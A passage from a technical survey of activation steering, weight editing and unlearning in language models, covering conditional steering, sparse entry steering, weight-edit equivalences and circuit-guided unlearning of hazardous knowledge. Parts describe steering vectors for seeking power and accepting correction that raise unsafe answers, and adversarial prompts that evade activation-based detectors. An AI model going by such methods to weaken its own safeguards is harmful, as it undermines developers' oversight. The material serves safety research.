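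A side effect can also come from a mixed direction, as when a politeness vector is partly a length vector. A control with shuffled labels can't detect this problem, because randomly swapping which reply in each pair counts as polite averages out the differences in both politeness and length. The shuffled vector will do little whether the original was pure or mixed. A better test is to match the two sets of examples for length, or to subtract the suspected component from the vector and measure how much of the side effect remains. Li and colleagues used the second method and obtained a reduction of 11 to 25%, which suggests that a single mixed-in direction was responsible for only a modest part of the effect.

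Overlap between vectors also doesn't explain why side effects are often asymmetric. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so if overlap alone caused side effects, steering towards A should affect B much as steering towards B affects A. Ong and colleagues found that the two effects were opposite in 18 to 26% of the pairs where both were significant. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, cosine similarity correlated weakly with the direction of a side effect (0.29) and hardly at all with its size (0.04).

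The remaining possibility is that different vectors act on the same components in later layers. Cheng and colleagues found that quite different refusal vectors worked through largely the same circuit. Two of Ong and colleagues' results also fit this idea. First, the size of a side effect depended mainly on which behaviour they measured and much less on which one they steered, as one would expect if many vectors reach the same sensitive components. Second, they used unsteered text alone to estimate how a push would change activations four or five layers later, and these estimates predicted side effects better than cosine similarity did. For the tenth of side effects predicted to be largest, they got the direction right in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

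This evidence is indirect, because a behaviour could be easy to disturb for other reasons, and the prediction method doesn't identify any components. Activation patching would test this more directly. A researcher could steer the model while holding a suspected shared component at its unsteered value. If the intended effect and the side effect both disappeared, both would depend on that component, and a cleaner vector might not separate them. If only the side effect disappeared, the component would be a good place to block it.

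## Can steering be made narrower without tracing a circuit?

Blocking a shared component requires finding it first, which is the slow part of circuit work. Researchers have also tried to make steering narrower with faster methods that don't require knowing how the model produces the behaviour. They add the vector only on some inputs, change fewer entries of the activation, remove part of the vector, or turn the vector into small weight edits.

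### Steering only when needed

Conditional steering puts a gate in front of the steering vector v:

x + gαv

Here α is the strength, and g is 1 if a detector classifies the input as one that should be steered and 0 if it doesn't. A simple detector measures how closely the activations on the prompt line up with a second direction, such as one that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and sets g to 1 when the measurement passes a threshold.

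While the gate is closed, the model computes exactly what it would have without the intervention, so there are no side effects. In experiments by Kasliwal and colleagues, conditional steering caused far fewer mistaken refusals than ordinary steering. But the models also refused fewer harmful requests, which would happen if the detector missed some of them.

The detector has to be very accurate if the target is rare. Suppose it opens the gate on 90% of the prompts that need steering and on 5% of the others. If 100 prompts out of 10,000 need steering, the gate opens on 90 of them and on 495 of the others. It prevents 95% of the unnecessary steering, but about 85% of the prompts that are steered did not need it.

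A gate doesn't improve the vector either, so the side effects are the same as before whenever the gate is open. Adversarial prompts are a particular problem. Goyal and Daumé III found signs that disguised harmful requests produce activations close to those of harmless ones, so a detector that reads those activations could miss the prompts it is meant to catch.

Removing or scaling a sparse autoencoder feature does nothing where the feature is inactive, so these interventions have a built-in gate. Clamping a feature to a high value has no such gate, but a researcher can add one by applying the clamp only where the feature is already active. The encoder then determines where the clamp applies, so its detection errors carry over to the intervention. If a "French" feature is also active on some Spanish text, the clamp will change that text too. Directional ablation is gated more weakly because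 it has no threshold below which it does nothing. An instruction in the prompt has no gate, so when conditional feature steering does less damage than prompting, the gate may account for much of the difference.

### Changing fewer entries

A steering vector usually changes every entry of an activation. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, argue that this mixes helpful changes with harmful ones. When a matrix W multiplies an activation x, the result is

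Wx = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the columns of W. Each entry of x sets how much of one column goes into the output. Different columns make different words more likely, so pushing all the entries at once pushes the model towards many words, some of them unhelpful.

The first test used yes/no questions and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which answered 70.5% correctly without steering. Two existing methods that steer a whole attention head raised this to 71.6% and 73.7%. Steering just one of the head's 128 entries raised it to 74.5%. Steering four helpful entries raised it further, but adding two harmful ones brought it back down.

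That single entry was one of the best of the 32 or so they sampled, so luck may explain part of its lead. In their example, it also worked by making "yes" more likely and "no" less likely. If the model had been answering "no" too often, this would raise its score without improving its understanding of the questions.

The full method, AUSteer, uses pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question to select entries. An entry's score is the share of pairs in which its value is higher on the right answer or the share in which it is lower, whichever is larger. An entry that is higher on the right answer in 85 of 100 pairs scores 0.85, while one with a bigger average difference that is higher in only 55 scores 0.55. Feng and colleagues count pairs because activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so comparing the sizes of the differences would favor later layers.

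AUSteer then changes at most 100 of the highest-scoring entries:

new xᵢ = xᵢ + αrᵢxᵢ

where rᵢ is the score, with a minus sign if the entry is usually lower on right answers. An entry at zero stays at zero, so this rule also does nothing where a unit is silent. It can go wrong for negative values, though. If an entry is −1 on right answers and −2 on wrong ones, it is higher on right answers, so the rule enlarges it. But enlarging −1 makes it more negative, which moves it towards the wrong answers.

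The table gives average accuracy on five sets of common-sense and maths questions. SADI, which steers whole attention heads, had the highest average of the earlier methods in all three models.

| Method | Entries changed | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56.0% | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 3,584 or 4,096 | 58.5% | 81.1% | 80.6% |
| SADI | at least 256 | 59.5% | 82.1% | 80.8% |
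| AUSteer, attention heads | up to 100 | 59.6% | 82.8% | 83.2% |
| AUSteer, MLPs | up to 100 | 61.3% | 84.0% | 81.5% |

The choice of entries matters a great deal. In Gemma, randomly chosen entries gave 79.1%, less than a point above the unsteered model. Choosing them by counting pairs matters less, since choosing by the size of the difference still gave 83.1%. When Feng and colleagues kept the chosen entries but added a fixed amount to each, accuracy fell to 82.1%, the same as SADI. In this model, changing few entries was therefore not enough for AUSteer to beat SADI, and it also had to scale the change with the input.

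These results mostly measure efficacy, because the scores cover tasks that the steering was meant to improve. Human raters found the text about as good as with SADI or slightly better, which suggests no extra loss of fluency. But the main comparison doesn't test unrelated abilities. Cheng and colleagues also found that most entries of a refusal vector are dispensable, so much of a steering vector can probably be removed. This doesn't establish that the remaining entries cause fewer side effects, since a single entry usually contributes to many features.

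### Removing the harmful part of a vector

A third approach keeps the vector's effect and tries to remove its cost. Li, Fastowski and colleagues had removed each model's refusal direction from their steering vectors, with limited success. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, train a direction r for this purpose instead, and remove it from the steering vector v:

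v* = v − (r·v)r

This is directional ablation applied to the vector rather than to the model's activations. The goal of the search for r is to make refusals of harmful requests at least as likely as in the unsteered model, under two constraints. The cleaned vector must have nearly the same effect as the original on the model's output for relevant prompts, and it must not make refusals of harmless prompts more likely. Whenever the current r breaks a constraint, the search gives that constraint more weight.

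They tested vectors for accepting correction, seeking power and self-awareness, the behaviours they could steer most reliably. The table shows how often models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests, made plainly or with six kinds of adversarial prompt, averaged over the three behaviours.

| Steering vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
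| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Trained direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the trained direction eliminated about 93% of the added risk in Llama and all of it in the Qwen models. It also worked on three kinds of adversarial prompt not used in training. Llama's worst result fell from 51.2% to 8.3%, which was still above the unsteered model's worst result of 4.7%.

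The cleaned vectors mostly kept their intended effect. On average, they changed the behaviour 104.9% as much as the originals did in Qwen2.5-7B, 112.6% as much in Llama and 87.6% as much in Qwen2.5-14B. In Qwen2.5-14B, the figure was only about 75% for steering towards the behaviour rather than away from it.

The Qwen models became safer with the cleaned vectors than they had been without steering, so the vectors still have an off-target effect, though one that many developers would welcome. The search rewards any extra refusal that the constraints allow, and what is left of the vector seems to push these models towards refusing.

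Cleaning can also remove a benefit. The original self-awareness vector lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous by 4.4 percentage points, but the cleaned vector lowered it by only 0.2 points. On ordinary instructions, cleaning caused almost no additional refusals in any model.

Li and Kasneci conclude that a steering vector's harm to safety can be separated from its intended effect, but their other tests show that this depends heavily on the constraints. For one vector in Llama, dropping the constraint on harmless prompts raised refusals of those prompts by 13 points, and dropping both constraints raised them by 50 points and reversed the intended effect. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, removing two directions instead of one reduced risk further but cut the intended effect by more than half. So the part of a vector that harms safety lies close to parts that produce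 the intended effect.

Hewitt's counterexamples are a reason to test a cleaned vector at new strengths, and Li and Kasneci did so. They trained r at multipliers of 0.5 or less and tested it at up to 1.5 in both directions. The average rate of unsafe answers never rose more than 4.6 points above the unsteered model's in any combination of model, multiplier and type of prompt.

### How a weight edit can steer

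Gates and scaled pushes make the strength of steering depend on the input. A small weight edit can do the same. Take a matrix W with input x, and add a rank-one matrix uvᵀ. Then

(W + uvᵀ)x = Wx + u(vᵀx) = Wx + (v·x)u

because vᵀx is a single number, the dot product of v and x. The edited layer gives its old output plus some amount of u. In this formula u plays the part of the steering vector, and v determines the strength. For example, let u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 2). The input (3, 0) gives v·x = 0, so the output doesn't change. The input (3, 1) gives v·x = 2, so the edit adds (2, 0).

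Ordinary steering adds the same vector αu to every activation. A rank-one edit replaces α with v·x, so the size of the push depends on the input x. This acts as a gate with no threshold, so doubling x doubles the push, and an input that points against v reverses it. ROME's edit for changing a fact also has this form.

*Steer2Edit* uses the same form to turn a steering vector into edits of many components. A component here is the output matrix of one attention head or the output column of one MLP neuron. If W is the component's matrix and u is the steering vector for its layer, scaled to length 1, the edit is

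W′ = W + λukᵀ, where k = Wᵀu / |Wᵀu|

For an input h, the edit adds λ(k·h)u to the output. Because of how k is chosen, this term is proportional to the amount of u that the component already writes for that input. The edit therefore multiplies the component's output along u by 1 + λ/|Wᵀu|, where |Wᵀu| is the length of Wᵀu, and leaves its output in every other direction unchanged.

The number λ depends on g, the cosine similarity between u and the component's output for an average input:

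λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − τ, 0) / s

The researchers tune the settings that determine the threshold τ and the scale s. With τ = 0.4 and s = 0.1, a component with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1, so the edit strengthens what the component writes along u. One with g = −0.45 gets λ = −0.5, which weakens or reverses its opposition to u. One with g = 0.3 gets no edit. The calculation needs no training, but the tuning requires trying a range of settings on validation data.

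At matched performance on unrelated tasks, *Steer2Edit* outperformed the strongest steering method by 17.2% in safety and 9.8% in truthfulness, and shortened reasoning by 12.2% more. In Llama-2-7B, refusals of adversarial harmful requests rose from 49.9% to 88.2%, but the average score on maths, programming and common-sense questions fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. The edited model also refused about 66% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 60%. Ordinary steering caused about as many of these mistaken refusals when its safety score was 28 points lower than the edited model's.

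This comparison doesn't hold the choice of components fixed, so it does not show that weight edits are better than activation steering. Two of the three steering methods in the main experiments add a vector at one layer and the third adds vectors at every layer, whereas *Steer2Edit* selects individual heads and neurons across the network and gives each its own strength. Its advantage could come from the selection, from the dependence on the input, or from both.

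One variant gives some evidence of how much the push's dependence on the input matters. It kept the selected components and the values of λ but replaced k with a direction based on the average input, which makes the push much less selective. Llama-2-7B still refused 87.9% of the harmful requests, but its score on the other tasks fell to 21.8%. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model also lost more general ability with this variant than with the original. But for truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B, the two performed about equally well. Adding a constant push to only the selected components would show how much the selection achieves by itself.

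### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model

A weight edit from autumn 2026 shows why the equivalence matters. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at maths without using gradients. The small model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens on 93% of the competition problems in MATH-500. After Astra changed 0.016% of the small model's weights, the share of answers that hit the token limit fell to 33%, and the score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

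The edit removed an obstacle and probably added little mathematical ability. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports an independent test in which the unedited Qwen model already scored 44 to 52% with its long "thinking" mode switched off. Astra's edits to Gemma 3 270M, which seldom loops, raised its score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) describes how Astra made the edit. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a repetitive version of it. It then computed a difference of means, the usual method for making a steering vector, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a "loop direction" u.

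Astra then edited the second matrix of the MLP in layers 15 and 19. It changed each chosen column w to

w − α(u·w)u

With α = 1, the edit is directional ablation, since the column no longer writes anything along u. Applying it to every column raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9% to 33%. Raising α to 3 gave 48%, whereas a control edit with a random direction gave 12.5%. The final version used α = 6 on only 64 columns per layer and scored 55%. At that strength, a column that used to add 1 unit of u subtracts 5, so the edit does more than remove the direction.

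Every chosen column changes by some multiple of u. If vⱼ is that multiple for column j, and zero for the columns left alone, the edited matrix is W + uvᵀ. For an input h, it therefore outputs Wh + (v·h)u. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that this is activation steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. They therefore dispute the description of Astra's work as "native" weight editing. Astra still found an effective intervention, but its method was close to existing ones.

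The equivalence also suggests how to improve the edit. Wang and colleagues made it more effective by keeping u fixed and training v, which they call a "sensing vector". Barry chose v by solving a linear program. He labelled tokens in the model's own output as looping or productive, then looked for the v with the smallest sum of absolute values that would push looping tokens away from u by at least a set amount and barely move productive ones. No v could satisfy every condition, so the program penalised violations rather than ruling them out.

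Barry's edit with Astra's direction used 8 columns per layer instead of 64. In the same tests, it scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit. On instruction following, it scored 59.7%, compared with 61.9% for Astra's. When he also took the direction from the model's own output, the MATH-500 score was 47.8%. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that Astra's short invented texts gave a better direction than Qwen's real output.

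Changing only a few weights does not guarantee a selective edit. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) trained only 140 to 139,750 weights of the same Qwen model, selected using gradients. The selected weights were concentrated on one channel in each of the first three layers, the one whose value varied least from input to input. If a channel's value hⱼ is always about c, then changing the weight column that multiplies it by d adds about cd to the output for every token. Because this addition hardly depends on the input, the edit amounts to ordinary steering. Syed confirmed this by adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model, which matched the accuracy of an edit confined to those channels.

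With up to 16,000 tokens per answer, Syed's full-strength edits beat Astra's. At about 4,000 tokens, Syed's scored 39.5% and Astra's 6.7%. At about 32,000 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1% and Syed's about 45.7%, while combining Astra's edit with a half-strength version of Syed's largest edit scored 62.2%. A nearly constant push was therefore effective against looping, at least on these maths problems. The accuracy scores do not measure how much it changed text where the model would not have looped.

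## Does finding the mechanism first lead to better edits?

GPT-6 Astra stopped a small model from repeating itself without first working out which components cause the repetition. For editing, identifying those components is worth the effort only if it leads to better edits. Researchers have tested this mostly on factual knowledge, either replacing facts or removing them (unlearning), and their results conflict. The most useful experiments make the same edit to the components a search picked out and to an equal number of random components, then compare the results. Without that comparison, any advantage of the targeted edit could come from changing less of the model.

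### Tracing individual facts

The dispute began in 2023 over ROME, whose designers chose which layer to edit by averaging causal tracing results over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tests whether tracing an individual fact shows where to edit it.

The researchers took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect (the share of the right answer's lost probability that returns) around different MLP layers, then used ROME to edit the fact at nine layers. They scored each edit by the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that it achieved. For example, raising that probability from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

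If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work better where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. In regressions, the choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and the tracing effect alone accounted for 1.6%. Using both accounted for 94.8%, an improvement of 0.1 percentage points over layer alone.

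This was surprising because ROME worked well and tracing had seemed to explain why. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related method make their edits, yet an edit at layer 6 changed those facts anyway. The researchers suggest that many layers could store a fact, though only some happen to, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. One difficulty they note is that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so it ought to matter where information enters the residual stream.

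The 94.7% figure probably reflects mostly the difference between the last layer and the rest, since ROME averaged above 96% at every other tested layer. That would have left little variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these settings, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 points. It added the most when the task was to force the right answer from a noised prompt, which closely resembles tracing itself and has little practical use.

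The finding concerns short factual prompts in two models that are now old. Tracing still has some value, since it helped identify the last token of the subject's name as important, and ROME does work best at that token.

### Editing where the model looks a fact up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argued that the kind of localisation matters. They divided the recall of a fact into two stages. Early MLPs look the fact up, for example by adding an athlete's sport to the activation at the athlete's name. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing and attribution patching score components by their effect on the output, so Guo and colleagues expected both methods to favour components in the extraction stage. Editing those components might block the answer in one format but leave the fact available through other routes.

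They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The first dataset covers 1,567 athletes who play baseball, basketball or football. To find the lookup stage, they trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's activations and chose the MLPs in the layers where accuracy rose steeply, roughly layers 2 to 8. The second dataset was CounterFact, the collection of facts used to test ROME. Its answers are too varied for such classifiers, so they used path patching to find the components that write the answer directly, and then the MLPs that feed those components.

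The selections differed as expected, though more for attribution patching than for causal tracing. In edits of 16 CounterFact facts, attribution patching selected components containing 60% of the parameters in the extraction MLPs but only 9% of those in the lookup MLPs. For causal tracing, the shares were 30% and 36%, respectively.

The editing tasks were to change the sport the model gives for 16 or 64 athletes, to make it answer "golf" for every athlete who plays one particular sport, and to replace 16 or 64 facts from CounterFact. For each task, the researchers fine-tuned only the selected components, while training the model to keep its other facts and its ability to predict ordinary text. The lookup, output-based and random selections had the same number of parameters. Two further baselines trained every MLP or the whole model.

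All the selections did about equally well with the prompt format used in training, but they differed on multiple-choice questions. After edits to individual athletes, models edited at the lookup stage chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than models edited anywhere else. Lookup edits also did best on multiple-choice questions about CounterFact facts.

The researchers then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining restored up to 63% of the forgotten facts after edits based on causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits. Learning one athlete's sport shouldn't reveal another's, so the recovered facts had probably been hidden rather than removed. Classifiers also identified the original sport least often after lookup edits, whereas after output-based edits they identified it almost perfectly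 in some early layers.

These results are stronger evidence that output-based localisation is poor than that lookup localisation is necessary. Guo and colleagues describe the random and whole-model baselines as competitive on relearning. The table gives results from a related experiment, in which they made models forget which athletes play basketball. The middle columns show how often the models still gave the right answer.

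| Components trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Lookup editing worked best, but training the whole model came fairly close and lowered the general knowledge score by less than two points. The random selection of components failed even on the original prompt. This may be weak evidence about random components, because the selection used the learning rate tuned for causal tracing, and the best rate depended strongly on which components were trained.

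On some tasks, the choice of components made little difference. When the edit turned all the players of one sport into golfers, most methods performed about equally, though lookup did slightly better on multiple choice. Relearning was uninformative for this edit, because a model that relearns half the basketball players can generalize to the rest. On CounterFact, no edited model relearned more than 7% of the facts. The contrast between 63% and 20% therefore comes from a single task, tested on three models.

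### Knowledge planted in known weights

When localisation fails to help, the search may have found the wrong place. To rule this out, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, decided in advance where the knowledge would be stored. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B on facts about invented authors. When training on the facts that the models would later have to forget, they updated only a random tenth of the vectors that MLP neurons add to the residual stream. They then applied four unlearning methods, either to that tenth or to a different random tenth.

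Knowing the true location made no detectable difference. The two regions did not differ significantly on either of two measures of the balance between forgetting and retention, for any combination of method and model (all 16 p-values were above 0.3). With only five runs per condition, this doesn't prove that the regions are equivalent, but most of the differences were also small.

Perhaps the unlearning methods were too indirect to benefit from the right location, since they train on the model's answers and don't specify how the weights should change. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained the MLPs to reproduce, layer by layer, their outputs from before the model learned the facts. In Llama, the wrong region could be trained to do this about as well as the right one. In models trained without a planted location, random vectors also did better than the vectors chosen by three published localisation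 methods, clearly in OLMo2 and only slightly in Llama.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted knowledge in a similar way in *LACUNA* but reached a more favourable conclusion about localisation. They taught models with 1 and 7 billion parameters the email addresses, phone numbers and other details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups, and training on each group's details could change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. The aim was to make the models forget three groups and retain the other three.

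Boglioni and colleagues scored how well each unlearning method concentrated its changes on the weights that held the unwanted details, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, while an "oracle" method restricted to the right weights scored 0.915. SimNPO still suppressed the email addresses almost as well as the oracle. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about other people and counted how many of the 100 forgotten people's details leaked in 200 attempts. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO was just as resistant to leaking numerical details as the oracle.

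Choosing the right weights may therefore matter more for making an edit last than for changing the model's immediate answer. However, the main comparison is between the oracle and other unlearning methods. It does not include the same training applied to an equal number of random weights, a test that localisation failed in the experiments by Lee and colleagues. The oracle's task was also unusually easy because the details to be kept were, by design, in different weights from those to be removed.

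### Circuits that move during training

A circuit describes the model before the edit, and fine-tuning may change which components matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, extracted circuits repeatedly while fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They measured how much a circuit changed by adding up how much each connection's effect had changed. The circuits changed even for tasks the models had already mastered, including sets of examples that a model answered perfectly from the start. Connections involving attention generally changed more than those involving MLPs.

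Chen and colleagues then trained only the 800 components in the circuit found at the start, and compared this with training 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP parts. On arithmetic, both selections did better than training the whole model, but the circuit had no substantial advantage over the random set. They suspect that training fewer parameters makes the task easier whichever ones are chosen. They also argue that the circuit found at the start leaves out components that would have become important later, and that freezing those components limits the model's performance.

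They argue that localisation has seemed to help with unlearning because unlearning studies mostly target factual knowledge, which depends heavily on MLPs, whose circuits move less. To test this, they removed two abilities from a model. One was knowledge measured by WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test whose questions stand in for hazardous biology. The other was induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, which depends mainly on attention. The model also had to keep answering elementary science questions. They measured forgetting as 100% minus accuracy on the removed ability.

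| Ability removed | Components trained | Forgetting | Science accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | Whole model | 68.5% | 46.7% |
| WMDP-Bio | Random | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| WMDP-Bio | Circuit | 73.6% | 45.7% |
| Induction | Whole model | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Induction | Random | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Induction | Circuit | 95.5% | 36.7% |

The circuit's lead over the random set was larger for biology (2.0 points of forgetting and 1.6 of science accuracy) than for induction (0.3 and 0.8). This matches the predicted pattern, but the gaps are too small to be much evidence for it. When the whole model was free to change, the MLP part of the biology circuit still moved about two-thirds as far as the MLP part of the induction circuit.

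A different experiment supports their case better. They fine-tuned a model on arithmetic, extracted the circuit afterwards, and used it to choose which components to train in a fresh copy of the original model. This copy did substantially better on both arithmetic and the science questions than one trained using the early circuit. Only the choice of components differed, which suggests that the timing of the search matters. The result covers one task, and the method isn't practical yet because the model has to be fully trained once to find out which components to train. Making the early circuit larger also helped, but the best sizes included nearly 80% of the model's components, which is close to training everything.

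### Separating what to forget from what to keep

A search for the components behind unwanted knowledge will also pick up components that other tasks need. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an unlearning method, tries to tell them apart by extracting one circuit for the knowledge to be forgotten and another for a task to be kept. It combines noising and denoising to find out whether a component needs all of its inputs or just one, then uses a logic solver to work out which components have to change.

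Suppose the unwanted answer needs both components A and B, and a task we want to keep needs both B and C. Changing A alone is then enough. But if either A or B can produce the unwanted answer alone, both have to change, which creates a conflict at B because the other task needs it. CLUE trains components like A for forgetting only, and components like B for forgetting and preserving the other task at the same time.

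Chen and colleagues used CLUE to remove cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, while trying to preserve its ability to classify sentiment. CLUE reached 73.3% forgetting and 91.0% accuracy on sentiment, compared with 70.8% and 77.1% for the strongest competing method. But the original model had scored only 72.7% on sentiment. CLUE had therefore trained the model to do the task better, so the 91.0% is a poor measure of how well it preserved the model's original behavior.

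Accuracy on unrelated tests is more informative, and it fell from 62.4% to 38.8%. Across all the experiments on biology and cybersecurity, it ended between 39 and 50%. Rival methods usually did slightly worse. CLUE also changed 56 to 58% of the parameters in these experiments, a lot for a method meant to be precise. When the researchers let the second stage of training change every component, not just those in conflict, accuracy on sentiment fell by 26 points. Restricting the training clearly helped, but the main experiments don't compare it with training a random selection of components of the same size, so the benefit may not depend on the logic solver's choices.

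Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, introduced a method called LOCUS that makes much smaller changes. They wrote pairs of hazardous and harmless questions on the same topic and patched activations in both directions between them, to find components that were both necessary and sufficient for the hazardous answers. They searched whole layers first, then the attention and MLP blocks within the important layers, and then individual matrices. For each selected matrix W, they found the directions in its input that best distinguish the two kinds of question and took out whatever those directions share with ordinary tasks. The first edit is

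W′ = W(I − λQQᵀ)

where the columns of Q are the remaining directions, I is the identity matrix and λ is the strength. With λ = 1, this is directional ablation applied to the matrix's input. A short round of training then suppresses what is left of the capability, and skips any change that would be expected to affect ordinary tasks.

In Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on WMDP's biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions fell from 62.1% to 38.9%, while the model kept 95.8% of its general ability. Training the whole model to get the answers wrong lowered accuracy to 39.8% and kept 87.4% of general ability. The results in two smaller models were similar.

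The unwanted knowledge was concentrated but not confined to a few places, with the top fifth of the matrices carrying 47 to 58% of the total causal effect in the three models. Even so, an edit limited to 1% of Qwen's parameters lowered accuracy to 41.2%. At matched forgetting, a localised edit kept 94.8% of general ability without the extra protection for ordinary tasks and 95.7% with it, so most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the edit local. As with CLUE, though, the main comparison is with other unlearning methods, so it doesn't show how much depends on choosing the right 1%. The forgotten knowledge also came back with enough retraining, though more slowly than after the other methods.

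It is also unclear how reliably repeated searches find the same components. Repeated runs of LOCUS gave similar accuracy, and the share of components that CLUE labelled as conflicting varied by only about 1.5 percentage points. But two runs can agree on both measures and still select different components. *Navigating by Old Maps* checks this more directly by comparing how circuits found from two random fifths of the data rank the same connections. After unlearning by training the whole model, the rank correlation in the biology task was 0.96 for MLP connections and 0.78 for attention connections. In the induction task, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.75. The attention part of a circuit therefore depends noticeably on which examples the researcher uses.

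### Comparing the explanations

Poor localisation methods explain part of the conflict. Edits guided by causal tracing or attribution patching generalised much worse than edits to the lookup stage, and often worse than training the whole model. But poor localisation can't explain all of it, because Lee and colleagues knew exactly where the facts were, and this didn't improve their edits.

Moving circuits can't explain the 2023 result either, at least for ROME. ROME computes its change to the weights in a single step, so the circuit has no long training period in which to drift. Movement is a better explanation when researchers fine-tune a model for many steps, and the arithmetic experiment with the later circuit supports it in that case.

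Redundancy could explain both of these cases. If many parts of a model can override a fact, edits will work in places where tracing finds nothing, and a random tenth of the neurons will work as well as the right tenth. Redundancy could also explain why training the lowest-scoring components still made models refuse in the experiments by Kasliwal and colleagues. But it can't be the full explanation, because Guo and colleagues found that the location of an edit mattered a great deal for multiple-choice questions.

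Differences in how the studies measured success may reconcile most of these findings. In the sports experiments, all the selections gave similar results on the original prompt and differed only when the format changed or the model was retrained. SimNPO looked almost as good as the oracle until Boglioni and colleagues tried to bring back the email addresses. The 2023 study tested paraphrases, but these kept the same sentence-completion format, which Guo and colleagues consider a weaker test than multiple choice. Location may therefore matter little for changing an answer, because many components can override the answer, but matter more for removing the knowledge behind it.

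Nobody has tested this account directly. One way would be to plant facts in known weights, copy the model, and unlearn the facts in both copies with the same training method, updating only those weights in one copy and an equally large random set in the other. Retraining both copies would then show how many facts return in each. The result is uncertain because random selections did fairly well on relearning in the sports experiments.

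Even locating a mechanism exactly would not prevent side effects if the same weights also serve other purposes. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) treats overlap with knowledge the model should keep as a difficulty separate from location. In CLUE's biology and cybersecurity experiments, 32 to 44% of components were in conflict before unlearning, and only 4 to 16% could be changed without regard to the task being kept.

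## Are a model's parts separate enough to be edited one at a time?

An edit that changes only one behaviour must target a part of the model that does only one job. The neuron is an obvious candidate because it is the smallest part of an MLP with its own activation. For years, most interpretability researchers thought neurons mixed too many jobs to be useful for this, but in late 2026 several groups argued that this view was mistaken, or at least exaggerated.

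### Why researchers gave up on neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Switching it off to stop the model recognising cats would probably also have made the model worse at recognising cars. Neurons in language models seemed just as hard to interpret. In 2023 Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

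Superposition became the leading explanation for polysemanticity. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe in neurons, from superposition, which is one possible cause of it. The cause determines whether a better choice of direction can fix the problem.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features along the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The directions are perpendicular, so there is no superposition, but each feature involves both neurons. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the activation is (0.6, 0.8). Switching off the first neuron leaves (0, 0.8), which corresponds to 0.64 of the first feature and 0.48 of the second, even though the second was absent before. Ablating the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead would remove the first feature without affecting the second.

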